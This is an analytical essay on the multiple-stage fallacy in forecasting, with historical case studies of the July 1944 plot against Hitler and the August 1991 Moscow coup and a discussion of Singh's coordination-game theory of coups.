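The American presidential election of November 2016 is an example of linked outcomes. Donald Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, three states in Hillary Clinton's "firewall", which Quanta Magazine (2016) described as nearly miraculous. Three independent upsets would have been remarkable, but the states have much in common, so whatever misled pollsters in one could mislead them in the others. A reader commenting on the Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20* complained that the consortium's forecast had not allowed enough for such errors, and thought that FiveThirtyEight, the site founded by the statistician Nate Silver, had handled them better.

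### The multiple-stage fallacy

Silver had neglected the same sort of dependence a year earlier. In August 2015 he listed six hurdles between Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and multiplied to get 0.5⁶ = 0.0156, or about a 2% chance of the nomination. By early 2016 Trump had cleared four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

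Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used this case in a Facebook post to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number. Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in the usual version of this argument.

The gravest is to use the wrong probabilities. For three steps, the correct formula is

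P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

and it holds whether or not the steps are independent. To fill it in, one has to imagine that A and B have already happened and ask what that would reveal about the world. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this don't revise their beliefs nearly enough, because imagining a surprise moves them less than actually being surprised.

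Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, who clears each hurdle 90% of the time, or a weak one, who clears it 10% of the time. In advance, he has a 50% chance of clearing any given hurdle, yet his chance of clearing all six is about ½ × 0.9⁶ = 27%, because the strong candidate nearly always gets through the early hurdles and the weak one hardly ever does. After four successes he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of clearing the last two is 0.9² = 81%.

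People also forget that there may be more than one way to reach an outcome. Most lists of steps would include secrecy as essential, but the Florentines deposed the Duke of Athens even though their secret was out.

People are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. For a ten-step plan to have a 90% chance of success, each step needs about a 99% chance, and few people will give ten estimates that high. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more stages. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* makes a related complaint that Silver's choice of six stages, rather than four or seven, was arbitrary.

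Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found an inconsistency in Silver's estimate that doesn't depend on how the race turned out. Each of the seventeen original candidates faced similar hurdles, so the same method would give each about a 2% chance. Those chances add up to roughly a third, but they should add up to 100%, since somebody had to win.

The outcome is weaker evidence, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and more careful statement of the objection, accepts that a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. It argues that the mistake was claiming that, even after clearing four hurdles, Trump would have at best an even chance at each of the others.

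Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (writing as jefftk, 2016) replied that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had looked for alternative routes and found none that added much. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine oneself properly surprised, and that the vague categories of "other" failures in his first version had added up to 75%, which he later corrected.

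Kaufman also defended the method in general, because breaking a project into steps guards against the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long and difficult their own projects will be. Businesses routinely use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and he thinks it works much better there than a single guess. But businesses can measure how many people pass each stage, and nobody has done this for the stages of a coup. In the discussion of Kaufman's estimate, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used the method all the time. That is one person's memory, but Yudkowsky offered only two cases against the method.

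Another comment on the cryonics estimate shows how hard it is to get the conditional probabilities right. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step. Similarly, if coup plotters have recruited forty officers and nobody has informed on them, that is evidence that the army dislikes the government, and the remaining steps are more likely to succeed than they seemed at the start.

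*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns of the opposite mistake, in which listing many separate routes to an event can make it look too likely. Ten routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works if they are independent, but the chance may be close to 10% if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

### How people judge a chain of events

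Psychologists have mostly found that people overestimate the probability of chains of events, the opposite of the error that worries Yudkowsky. Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) tested this with gambles. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was 48% (0.9⁷) rather than 50%. Most also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance of winning.

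*Judgment under Uncertainty*, the 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, explains both results by anchoring. People start from the chance of a single draw and don't move far enough away from it. According to the paper, this makes people too optimistic about plans that need many things to go right, and makes them underrate the danger that one of many parts in a complex system will fail. A conspirator could easily make both errors, overrating the plan and underrating the chance that at least one accomplice will talk.

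Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had students learn the contents of several boxes of marbles by watching samples, then estimate the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. In the first experiment, the estimates were too high by 18 percentage points on average, and by 17 after more practice. In a second experiment, students who could see their earlier estimates for each box overestimated by 8 points, compared with 20 for those who relied on memory.

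Most of the students who worked from memory seemed to average the two chances, giving more weight to the lower one, instead of multiplying them. With 80% of the weight on the lower chance, 50% and 80% average to 56%, when the right answer is 40%. An average can never fall below the lower of the two numbers, so people who average will never notice that a plan is less likely to succeed than its least likely step.

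These experiments don't contradict Yudkowsky, because they test people who estimate the odds of a whole plan at once, while he criticises people who assign a cautious probability to each step and multiply. A plotter who pictures his plan as a story will probably overestimate its chances, though a critic who breaks the same plan into steps can easily underestimate them.

How far the laboratory results apply to coups is uncertain, because coups, unlike draws from a bag of marbles, have no known odds. But people also reason badly about real events that happen only once. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, 39 participants estimated the chances of two such events and of both together, and 56% of their sets of answers broke the rules of probability. Evidence about very unlikely outcomes is also scarce. *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) found 272 works with experiments on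 probability estimates, but only 37 reported their data well, and those contained almost nothing on events with a chance below 10%. Plans with many steps can easily fall in that range, since ten steps at 75% each have a joint chance of less than 6%.

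## The plot of 20 July 1944, step by step

On 20 July 1944 a group of German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler with a bomb and take over the state. Hitler survived, and by about midnight the coup had collapsed and its leaders were dead. Historians have since reconstructed much of the day to within a few minutes, so for most of what went wrong we can ask whether the cause was bad luck, bad planning or something that no planner could have fixed.

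### The plan

The conspirators needed troops, and the most useful ones belonged to the Replacement Army, which trained recruits and held reserves inside Germany. Its staff had an official emergency plan called Valkyrie for putting down unrest, such as an uprising by the millions of foreign forced labourers. Henning von Tresckow, a staff officer on the eastern front, and Friedrich Olbricht, a general at the Replacement Army's headquarters in Berlin, adapted Valkyrie for a coup. Once Hitler was dead, they would announce that a clique of Nazi Party leaders was trying to seize power. The Replacement Army's soldiers, believing that they were defending the regime, would then occupy the ministries, radio stations and telephone exchanges and arrest the leaders of the party and the SS.

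Only Hitler or General Friedrich Fromm, the commander of the Replacement Army, could trigger Valkyrie. Fromm knew officers were plotting, but he neither joined nor reported them. The conspirators hoped he would join them once Hitler was dead. If he refused, they would have to arrest him and issue the orders in his name.

The army had sworn a personal oath to Hitler, and Hoffmann (1984), in *Warum misslang das Attentat vom 20. Juli 1944?*, argues that nobody could have turned it against the regime while he lived. The conspirators also feared that Hermann Göring, head of the air force, or Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS and the police, would continue the regime and the war after Hitler's death, so they hoped to kill all three at once.

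Only a handful of the conspirators ever came near Hitler, and some of those could not bring themselves to kill him. Claus von Stauffenberg, a colonel who had lost an eye, his right hand and two fingers of his left in North Africa, gained access to Hitler in the summer of 1944 when he became Fromm's chief of staff. He was also the only conspirator in Berlin with enough drive and authority to run the coup if Fromm refused. So he planned to leave a bomb in Hitler's conference room at the Wolf's Lair, the headquarters in East Prussia, then get out and fly about 500 kilometres back to Berlin to lead the coup. Hoffmann calls this absurd by general staff standards, since the commander of the operation also had to carry out his own orders at the front.

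### Earlier attempts

The group had already made at least five attempts on Hitler's life. On 13 March 1943 Tresckow's circle got a bomb aboard Hitler's plane, but it did not go off. Eight days later Rudolf von Gersdorff, an intelligence officer, was ready to blow himself up beside Hitler at an exhibition in Berlin, but that attempt also failed. Between November 1943 and March 1944 three more officers were willing to act, but Hoffmann writes that circumstances and accidents stopped them. None of these failures exposed the group, so it could keep trying.

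Stauffenberg attended Hitler's conferences on 6 and 11 July 1944 without acting, and tried again on 15 July. Olbricht and his chief of staff, Albrecht Mertz von Quirnheim, sent out the first alert that day before they knew whether the bomb had gone off, to give the troops a head start. But Himmler was not at the conference. Stauffenberg telephoned Berlin to ask whether he should act anyway, and the generals there could not decide. After about a quarter of an hour he and Mertz decided to go ahead without their approval, but when he got back the meeting was just ending, and he had to give a report himself in the next one. This is Hoffmann's reconstruction; Heinemann, in *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs* (2020), thinks Stauffenberg's reasons for not acting will never be entirely clear.

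The conspirators barely managed to pass off the alert as an exercise. Fromm fully understood what was going on but only reprimanded Olbricht. The plot stayed secret, but the conspirators could not risk another false alarm. On 20 July they would have to give up their head start and wait for news of Hitler's death before alerting any troops.

### The day

Stauffenberg landed near the Wolf's Lair at 10:15 with his aide, Werner von Haeften, and two packets of explosive. Later that morning they learned that the conference would start early, at 12:30. Stauffenberg asked for a room where he could change his shirt, and he and Haeften began to prepare the bomb there. A sergeant opened the door and told them to hurry. Stauffenberg left with only one packet in his briefcase, put the briefcase down near Hitler, and walked out of the conference.

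Hoffmann places the explosion between about 12:40 and 12:50, and the time usually given is 12:42. The blast killed four people and injured about twenty. Hitler escaped with minor injuries.

According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Hitler survived because someone happened to move the briefcase under the table's heavy support. Hoffmann does not rule this out, but notes that the investigators found no reason to believe it. He also thinks it matters little, because Stauffenberg could not know where in the room Hitler would be standing, or that nobody would touch the briefcase, so he needed a bomb that would kill everyone present. The police explosives expert concluded that the two packets together would have done so. Hoffmann therefore blames the missing packet, and suggests that the sergeant's interruption made the two men think he had realized what they were doing. That is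 an inference, since neither man left an explanation.

Hoffmann also rejects the story that a last-minute move from a concrete bunker to a wooden hut weakened the blast. Hitler had held his conferences in the hut since he returned to the Wolf's Lair on 14 July, and Stauffenberg had attended one there on 15 July.

Stauffenberg, believing that Hitler was dead, bluffed his way past the checkpoints and took off at about 13:15. He was leading the coup but spent the next two and a half hours in the air.

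Erich Fellgiebel, the army's chief of signals, was to report the result to Berlin and then cut the Wolf's Lair's communications. He reported that something terrible had happened and that the Führer was alive. The conspirators in Berlin could not tell from this whether the bomb had gone off early or the guards had found it, or whether Stauffenberg was dead, under arrest or on his way back. Hoffmann argues that they had little to lose by going ahead, because they could no longer hide the plot. But Olbricht and two other generals went to lunch, perhaps hoping to cover up this attempt as they had the alert of 15 July.

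Historians disagree about when the orders went out. Heinemann writes that Mertz sent preparatory orders from 14:00. Hoffmann says that the generals did almost nothing until Stauffenberg was back, and the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* puts the launch of Valkyrie at about 16:00. These accounts may partly describe different stages, since a preparatory order is not an order to march. The alert reached Berlin's guard battalion just after 16:10, according to Hagen (1955), *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*, a report written in October 1944 by a loyal lieutenant attached to the battalion. Heinemann gives nearly the same time. The battalion, which was to seal off the government quarter, therefore received its alert about three and a half hours after the explosion.

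Stauffenberg reached the headquarters at about 16:30 and told Fromm that Hitler was dead. Fromm had already telephoned Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel at the Wolf's Lair and learned that Hitler was alive, so whatever block Fellgiebel had imposed was no longer working. Fromm refused to take part and declared Stauffenberg under arrest. Stauffenberg, Olbricht and Mertz arrested him instead.

Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion, was a committed Nazi. Paul von Hase, the city commandant and a conspirator, expected him to obey as long as he believed the official story. Remer did begin to seal off the government quarter, but Hagen, who was at the barracks only because he had given a lecture there that afternoon, grew suspicious. On the way there he thought he had seen Walther von Brauchitsch, a retired field marshal, driving through Berlin in full uniform, though he treated the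 sighting as doubtful in his own report. He also disliked the announcement that "the armed forces" had taken over the government, because it named no leader. He went by motorcycle to Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who received him at 17:25. Goebbels knew about the bomb but not about the coup, so Hagen pointed out of the window at a truckload of the battalion's soldiers driving past.

Remer arrived at Goebbels's house at 18:55. At about 19:00 Goebbels put him on the telephone to Hitler, who gave him command of all the army's troops in Berlin. The visit turned Remer's battalion against the conspirators. Hagen's account flatters both himself and Remer. Hitler's secretary, Martin Bormann, wrote in a message printed with it that, according to evidence from a later trial, Remer had at first been inclined to carry out all his orders and had gone to Goebbels only after Hase, one of the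 conspirators, allowed it.

The time of the first broadcast that Hitler was alive is also uncertain. Heinemann puts it at 17:00, and other accounts at about 18:30. Hagen was still breaking the news to Remer's officers at around 18:00, which fits the later time better.

Most military districts outside Berlin took some time to decode the orders. The telex beginning "The Führer Adolf Hitler is dead" reached them along with radio reports that he was alive, and most commanders waited to see what would happen. In Vienna, Prague and Kassel the army carried out some of the orders, and in Paris it arrested the leaders of the SS and its security service. But Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, the commander in the west, refused to continue with the coup once he learned that Hitler was alive.

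Three of Olbricht's own staff officers, Franz Herber, Bolko von der Heyde and Karl Pridun, ended the coup, although Remer usually gets the credit. Heinemann shows that Remer's men reached the Replacement Army's headquarters only at about 23:30, more than four hours after his promise to Hitler, though the walk from Goebbels's house takes about ten minutes. The SS, the Gestapo and the air force in Berlin had done nothing useful either. At about 21:00 the three officers asked Olbricht what was going on, got no convincing answer and armed themselves. At about 22:30 shooting broke out in the corridors, and Stauffenberg was wounded. The loyal officers freed Fromm, who had Stauffenberg, Olbricht, Mertz and Haeften shot in the courtyard at around midnight, perhaps partly to hide how much he had known.

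### Four kinds of cause

Chance played a part at several points. The conference started early, a sergeant opened a door, and Hitler was standing where he could survive the blast from a single packet of explosive. Hagen happened to be giving a lecture on the day of the coup, and he may have only imagined seeing the uniformed field marshal who alarmed him.

The plan also had flaws that the plotters could see in advance. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, Stauffenberg had to be in two places at once, and the plan relied on the spontaneous cooperation of senior officers who knew nothing about it. Hoffmann adds that there is no trace of a plan for what to do if Hitler survived, which is strange after so many failed attempts.

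Communication failed in both directions. Fellgiebel's message was too vague to act on. General Fritz Lindemann, who had the only copy of the proclamation he was to read over the radio, never appeared. The conspirators never got control of a radio station, partly because the signals specialists they had counted on did not come. Wolfram Röhrig, the officer who ran the message centre at headquarters, became suspicious and began to delay their orders.

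Heinemann's evidence is strongest on the lack of support. Herber, von der Heyde and Pridun were ordinary staff officers, not fanatics. Their personnel files call them good National Socialists, but the army required some such phrase. Heinemann suggests that they may have acted out of ambition, loyalty to their oath, fear of ending up on the losing side, or resentment that Olbricht and Stauffenberg had not trusted them. That resentment would have come from the plot's secrecy. The conspirators had told very few people at headquarters so that nobody could betray them, and the colleagues they left out heard the truth from the radio.

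Fromm's refusal, the caution of the district commanders, Remer's telephone call and the revolt of the staff officers all depended on Hitler being alive, so they were not independent causes of the plot's failure.

### If Hitler had died

If the bomb had killed Hitler, the conspirators could have sent the orders soon after Fellgiebel's message, Fromm would have had a reason to join them, and Olbricht's staff could not have heard on the radio that Hitler was alive. German History in Documents and Images judges that the conspirators had relatively good prospects, because they had access both to Hitler and to the Replacement Army. Hoffmann, however, thinks that the coup would have had hardly any chance even with Hitler dead.

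Hoffmann argues that Stauffenberg was unlikely to get out of the Wolf's Lair, that the generals in Berlin had already shown on 15 July that they would hesitate, and that Himmler or Göring could have taken over the regime and crushed the coup. He adds that Germany had lost the war and no new government could have prevented its occupation.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Stauffenberg did get out. The generals hesitated on 15 July over whether to kill Hitler without Himmler, and they might have been bolder with Hitler already dead. Himmler is the most serious problem, though his forces in Berlin were slow to act on 20 July. The objection about the war concerns what the conspirators could have achieved with power, not whether they could have taken it. With Hitler dead, they might well have held power for the seven days Powell and Thyne require for a successful coup, but they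 would probably still have failed to get the peace they wanted.

### If the orders had gone out earlier

If Hitler had survived but the guard battalion had received its alert three hours earlier, at about 13:10, Hagen would not yet have reached the barracks, and the battalion could have sealed off the government quarter by mid-afternoon. Soldiers might have reached Goebbels, who still knew nothing of the coup at 17:25, before he could react.

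But somebody would have had to send those orders while Stauffenberg was in the air, and nobody else in Berlin had the authority to overrule Fromm. An earlier coup would also have alarmed the regime sooner. Keitel could have told any general who telephoned him that Hitler was alive, just as he told Fromm.

In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) writes that the conspirators and their enemies agreed that the coup could not work unless Hitler died. Both sides believed that the soldiers admired Hitler too much to follow their generals against him. With Hitler alive, nobody believed the conspirators' claims that the whole army was behind them. Orbach says they might have isolated Hitler for long enough if they had taken the radio stations, but thinks this would have been extremely difficult.

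Events in Paris support Orbach. The army there carried out the arrests as planned, but the coup still collapsed when Kluge heard that Hitler was alive. The evidence is imperfect because by then the coup was also failing in Berlin, and Kluge had often wavered before. Still, it suggests that a faster start would have given the conspirators more prisoners and a few more hours, but probably not victory.

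### Luck, slack and support

Hitler survived because the conspirators were unlucky, but their plan left a great deal to luck. Stauffenberg, who had only three fingers, had to prepare the bomb in a borrowed room while others waited for him. He could not stay with it to make sure it killed Hitler, as Gersdorff had been willing to do, because he had to lead the coup in Berlin. He had both jobs because nobody else had both access to Hitler and the will to kill him, and nobody in Berlin could replace him. The plan had no slack mainly because the conspiracy had too few people.

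Many officers would probably have obeyed a legitimate-looking order from the plotters if Hitler had been dead, but very few would do so while he was alive. The plan could therefore have survived many other mishaps, but not the bomb's failure to kill him.

The conspirators also accepted worse odds than most plotters would. Shortly before the attempt, Stauffenberg asked Tresckow whether it still made sense, since it could no longer achieve any political purpose. Tresckow replied that it must go ahead "coûte que coûte", whatever the cost, to show the world that a German resistance existed. Because the conspirators would have acted even with little hope of success, their failure is weak evidence about how plots fare when plotters wait for good odds.

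More careful planning could have removed some of the causes. Stauffenberg and Haeften could have put both packets in the briefcase before they began to prepare the bomb, and Fellgiebel could have agreed with Berlin on clearer messages. But Tresckow had been looking since at least early 1943 for someone who could get close to Hitler and was willing to kill him, and by July 1944 the group had only Stauffenberg.

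## Hesitation and the need to look like the winner: Moscow, August 1991

On 20 July 1944 most of the German commanders who received the plotters' orders waited to see which side would win. In his 2014 book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that such guesses decide most coups, because officers back the side they expect to win even if they would have preferred the other. The Soviet coup of August 1991 is hard to explain if strength decides coups, because its leaders included the heads of the army, the police and the KGB (the security service), yet they gave up within three days.

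### Coups as coordination games

Earlier writers mostly compared coups to battles or elections. Edward Luttwak, whose *Coup d'État* is the best-known handbook on the subject, saw them as battles, won by the side with better tactics, speed and secrecy. Others saw them as elections, won by whoever persuades more officers and politicians that his cause is right. Singh rejects both views, and Orbach explains why. Soldiers on the two sides serve the same country and want to rule it without destroying it, so they seldom fight to the finish. And most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They thought about their own interests and their responsibility to their men, and chose the side they thought more likely to win.

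Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. He adapts a standard puzzle from game theory, the "battle of the sexes", in which two people would rather be together than apart but disagree about where to go. Suppose that Colonel A would like a coup to succeed, Colonel B would like the government to survive, and both dread fighting each other. With invented numbers for how much each outcome is worth to them, the game looks like this:

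| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the coup** | A gets 2, B gets 1 | both get 0 |
| **A backs the government** | both get 0 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |

Let q be the chance, as B sees it, that A will back the coup. B can expect q × 1 from joining the coup and (1 − q) × 2 from staying loyal, so he should join when

q ≥ 2(1 − q), which means q ≥ 2/3

B dislikes the coup but will join if he thinks A is at least two-thirds likely to join. A likes the coup and will join if he thinks B is at least one-third likely to. Their politics affect how much convincing they need, but either man can end up on either side.

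An army has many more than two commanders. Tucker (2016), in *Tweeting Turkey*, borrows an idea from Timur Kuran's work on protests and sorts them by threshold. Some will join a coup as soon as they hear of it, some need early signs of success, and some wait until the government has no chance. Take a garrison of ten units, one of which belongs to the plotters. Each of the other nine will join once its commander believes that enough units are already on the plotters' side:

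- one needs 1 unit, and another needs 2
- two need 4
- three need 5
- one needs 7, and another needs 9

If the commanders go only by what has happened, the plotters' unit brings over the first commander, and those two units bring over the second. No commander is willing to be the fourth to join, so the coup stalls at three units.

Now suppose that the plotters seize the radio station and announce that five units have joined them. If the commanders believe it, everyone who needs five or fewer units to have joined comes over, which makes eight units. The commander who needs seven follows, and then the one who needs nine. The announcement was false when the plotters made it, but more than five units end up joining. A claim of four units would have started the same chain, while a claim of three would have changed nothing.

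A government can use the same method. If it convinces everyone that only three of ten units still back the plotters, the other seven go back to barracks. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh gives the Spanish coup attempt of 1981 as his favourite example. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in his military uniform, with all his medals, to oppose the coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

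The message works best if everyone hears it at once. If one commander gets a private call saying that five units have joined, he may believe it and still worry that the other waiting commanders have heard nothing. A broadcast creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh used this to explain why Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader, failed when he called on the army to rise that spring. Guaidó made his appeal on Twitter, and an officer who saw it could not tell how many other officers had. He also had only low-ranking soldiers behind him, so commanders could learn little about who supported him.

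### Singh's evidence

Singh tested the theory with statistics from his list of coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and with detailed studies of seven events in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union. The Ghanaian studies draw on hundreds of hours of interviews, many with men who had led or put down coups.

The statistics support the theory only indirectly, because no dataset records what commanders believed. Singh used the plotters' rank and the history of earlier coups as stand-ins for those beliefs. Junior officers find it harder to look like winners, and they tend to fail. Where earlier coups have succeeded, officers should find a new one more believable.

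Sutton (2016), in a review that shares the title of Singh's book, *Seizing Power*, points out that rank fits the battle theory too, because a general can also order more troops into the street. In The Strategy Bridge, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz doubts the argument from history, because officers could blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters and judge a respected new leader on his own merits. Neither objection refutes Singh's theory, but they leave it relying mostly on his case studies.

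Rabinowitz finds some of those less convincing than Singh does. In 1967 junior officers tried to overthrow Ghana's military government, and Singh thinks they came close because they controlled the flow of information and left senior officers unsure what was happening. But the attempt failed when loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz takes this as a case where loyalty mattered more than messaging. Singh could reply that confusion kept the senior officers passive for hours, as his theory predicts, but that does not explain why it failed to stop the officers who made the arrests.

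Plotters may also fail to send a convincing message because the government is popular, in which case their weak message is only a symptom of that popularity. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, similarly thinks that game theory must start from a society's own history. A country used to bloodless coups needs a different analysis from one like Chile, where a coup was a complete break with the past.

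### The committee in Moscow

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, was due to sign a treaty on 20 August 1991 that would move much of the central government's power to the republics. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, had asked two of his officers in December 1990 to prepare measures for a state of emergency, and he had since brought other ministers into the plan. In late July his agents used a hidden microphone to listen to Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, discussing whether to replace several of these ministers, including Kryuchkov. The plotters therefore stood to lose their jobs if they did nothing, and the signing gave them a deadline.

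Few plotters have started with more power and resources than the State Committee on the State of Emergency. Its eight members included the vice president, Gennady Yanayev, the prime minister, Valentin Pavlov, the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, the interior minister, Boris Pugo, and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov. They ordered 250,000 pairs of handcuffs and 300,000 arrest forms. Kryuchkov doubled the pay of KGB staff and called them back from holiday.

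On the afternoon of 18 August the plotters cut the telephones at Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea. A delegation then told him to declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers to Yanayev. He refused, and they left him there under guard. In the Kremlin that evening Yanayev hesitated to take over the presidency and signed the decree only after the others persuaded him that they would share the responsibility.

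Early on 19 August state television announced that Gorbachev was ill and that the committee was in charge. It showed *Swan Lake* instead of its usual programmes. Tanks and other armoured vehicles drove into Moscow. The leaders of the Russian government met early at Yeltsin's country house outside the city. According to The Moscow Times (2019), they were not entirely surprised by the coup, but they were surprised that they were all still free. The KGB's Alpha commando unit was near the house, but nobody ordered it to arrest Yeltsin. He drove to the Russian parliament building, known as the White House, and at around midday climbed onto a tank outside it, denounced the committee's action as an illegal coup and called for a general strike.

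Yeltsin could do more than speak from a tank, because the committee had left much of the country's communications working. The Russian government could telephone and fax its supporters and the foreign press. A man interviewed for *Soviet Coup*, an article in the Australian socialist newspaper Green Left, said that the committee guarded the central television station, the telegraph office and the TASS news agency, but not the printing works. He also said that two of the divisions in Moscow had arrived without ammunition, with orders to take up their positions and wait. He thought that the committee had never seriously tried to seize power. His conclusion is partisan, and a simpler explanation fits the same facts. The plotters already held the highest offices, and they may have expected everyone to obey them out of habit.

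At five in the afternoon, five members of the committee held a televised press conference. Yazov and Kryuchkov, who controlled the soldiers and the secret police, did not attend, and neither did Pavlov. Yanayev's hands shook. He said that Gorbachev needed rest and would return to work when he recovered. A young journalist asked him whether he understood that he had carried out a coup d'état. That evening the state television news included footage of Yeltsin on the tank, so viewers across the country saw that someone was defying the committee and was still free. By then a few of the tanks sent to the White House had gone over to its defenders.

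On 20 August the committee's commanders planned an assault on the White House for that night, using the Alpha group, another KGB unit, paratroops and police, but it never took place. Thousands of people had surrounded the building with barricades. Pavel Grachev, the commander of the airborne forces, had taken part in planning meetings for the state of emergency earlier that month, but he was now in touch with Yeltsin's side and delayed. General Alexander Lebed, who had seen the crowd, warned that an attack would mean heavy bloodshed. The commanders of the two KGB units gave similar advice. Around one in the morning three young men died in a clash with an armoured column in a nearby underpass.

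Later that morning Yazov ordered the troops out of Moscow. He and Kryuchkov flew to Crimea, where Gorbachev refused to receive them. The authorities soon arrested the members of the committee, except Pugo, who killed himself before he could be arrested. Gorbachev returned to Moscow on 22 August, but Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup* points out that Yeltsin gained more from the failure because he had resisted the coup in public.

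### How waiting looks from outside

Plotters in a coup hesitate when they put off a decisive act until they have clearer signs of support. They may have good reasons to wait, but other people can see them waiting. An officer will reason that plotters who were sure of the army would have arrested their main opponent by now. He lowers his estimate of their chances and waits too, which leaves them with even less support. The generals in Berlin who went to lunch on 20 July 1944 lost hours this way, but few people outside their headquarters could see it, whereas in Moscow everyone with a television could see the plotters hesitate.

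Governments can make the same mistake. When Guaidó called on the Venezuelan army to rise, President Nicolás Maduro took about twelve hours to appear on television. Singh said in GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed* that the delay made Maduro look weak and made Singh himself wonder what was happening on Maduro's side.

In the garrison of ten units, hesitation has the opposite effect of a broadcast. Suppose everyone starts out believing the plotters have four units, just enough to tip the rest. The plotters then let a day pass without moving against the government, and the commanders revise their guess to three. Seven of the ten units now stay in barracks, though nobody's politics have changed and nobody has fired a shot. Near the tipping point, a small loss of confidence is enough to decide the outcome.

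The Soviet committee kept showing doubt. Yanayev had to be talked into signing, the committee presented its takeover as temporary, and it planned to put the state of emergency before the Soviet parliament a week later. Most of these steps made the takeover look more lawful, which mattered to men who already held office. But every general could also see from them that the outcome was still open. The British ambassador was immediately sceptical of the plot, in an analysis that the National Security Archive (2011) published on the coup's twentieth anniversary.

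### Misled, or unwilling to shoot

Singh thinks the committee was stronger than Yeltsin's side but lost because it came to believe it was weaker. In Orbach's summary, Yeltsin and his allies spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The committee began to doubt that its troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment. Rabinowitz calls the case a puzzle because the coup failed even though top military leaders supported it, and she finds Singh's explanation compelling.

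The officers who were supposed to carry out the assault offered a different explanation. They said they had been unwilling to kill civilians, and they also had reason to fear being blamed for any deaths. In April 1989 soldiers had broken up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, and about twenty people died. A parliamentary inquiry put much of the blame on the army. In January 1991 the Alpha group had helped to storm the television tower in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, where fourteen civilians died, and the leaders in Moscow denied having ordered it. If the officers' reluctance explains the result, the committee was right to doubt that its men would attack, and Yeltsin did not need to trick it.

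The two accounts overlap, because officers who expect politicians to disown them will be more willing to shoot if they are sure that those politicians will still be in power next month. In Vilnius the Soviet leadership appeared to be united, and the Alpha group went in. In Moscow the group was to attack a building that held a rival president, who might soon be their commander. Their reluctance therefore depended partly on who they thought would win, as Singh's theory requires. But the crowds in Moscow were much larger and mostly Russian, like many of the soldiers, so it is unclear whether the same men would have attacked if the committee had merely looked stronger.

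Memoirs and testimony cannot fully settle whether officers held back on principle or were waiting to see who would win. After the coup failed, principle was the safer explanation, so every officer had a reason to give it. Some of the delays, such as Grachev's, fit either motive.

The civilians outside the White House are also a problem for Singh's argument that street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup. *Eternal Russia* (1994), which includes an eyewitness account, partly supports him, stressing how inefficient the plotters were and how few people answered Yeltsin's call for defiance and a general strike. But the plotters needed to take one building, and with a few tens of thousands of people around it, taking it would have required a massacre instead of a police operation. They could have avoided this by arresting Yeltsin at his house on the first morning, before the crowd formed.

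### Ideology and the choice of cases

Orbach accepts the idea of coordination but thinks Singh's evidence is too narrow. Singh's data start in 1950, so they leave out the coups of interwar Europe, China's warlord period and 1930s Japan, and contain a great many African and Latin American cases from the era of decolonization and the Cold War. Seven of the eight case studies are from Ghana, so some of Singh's conclusions may fit Ghana better than coups in general. The most doubtful conclusion is that ideology hardly matters, because Ghanaian officers could dislike a government without regarding its leader as sacred.

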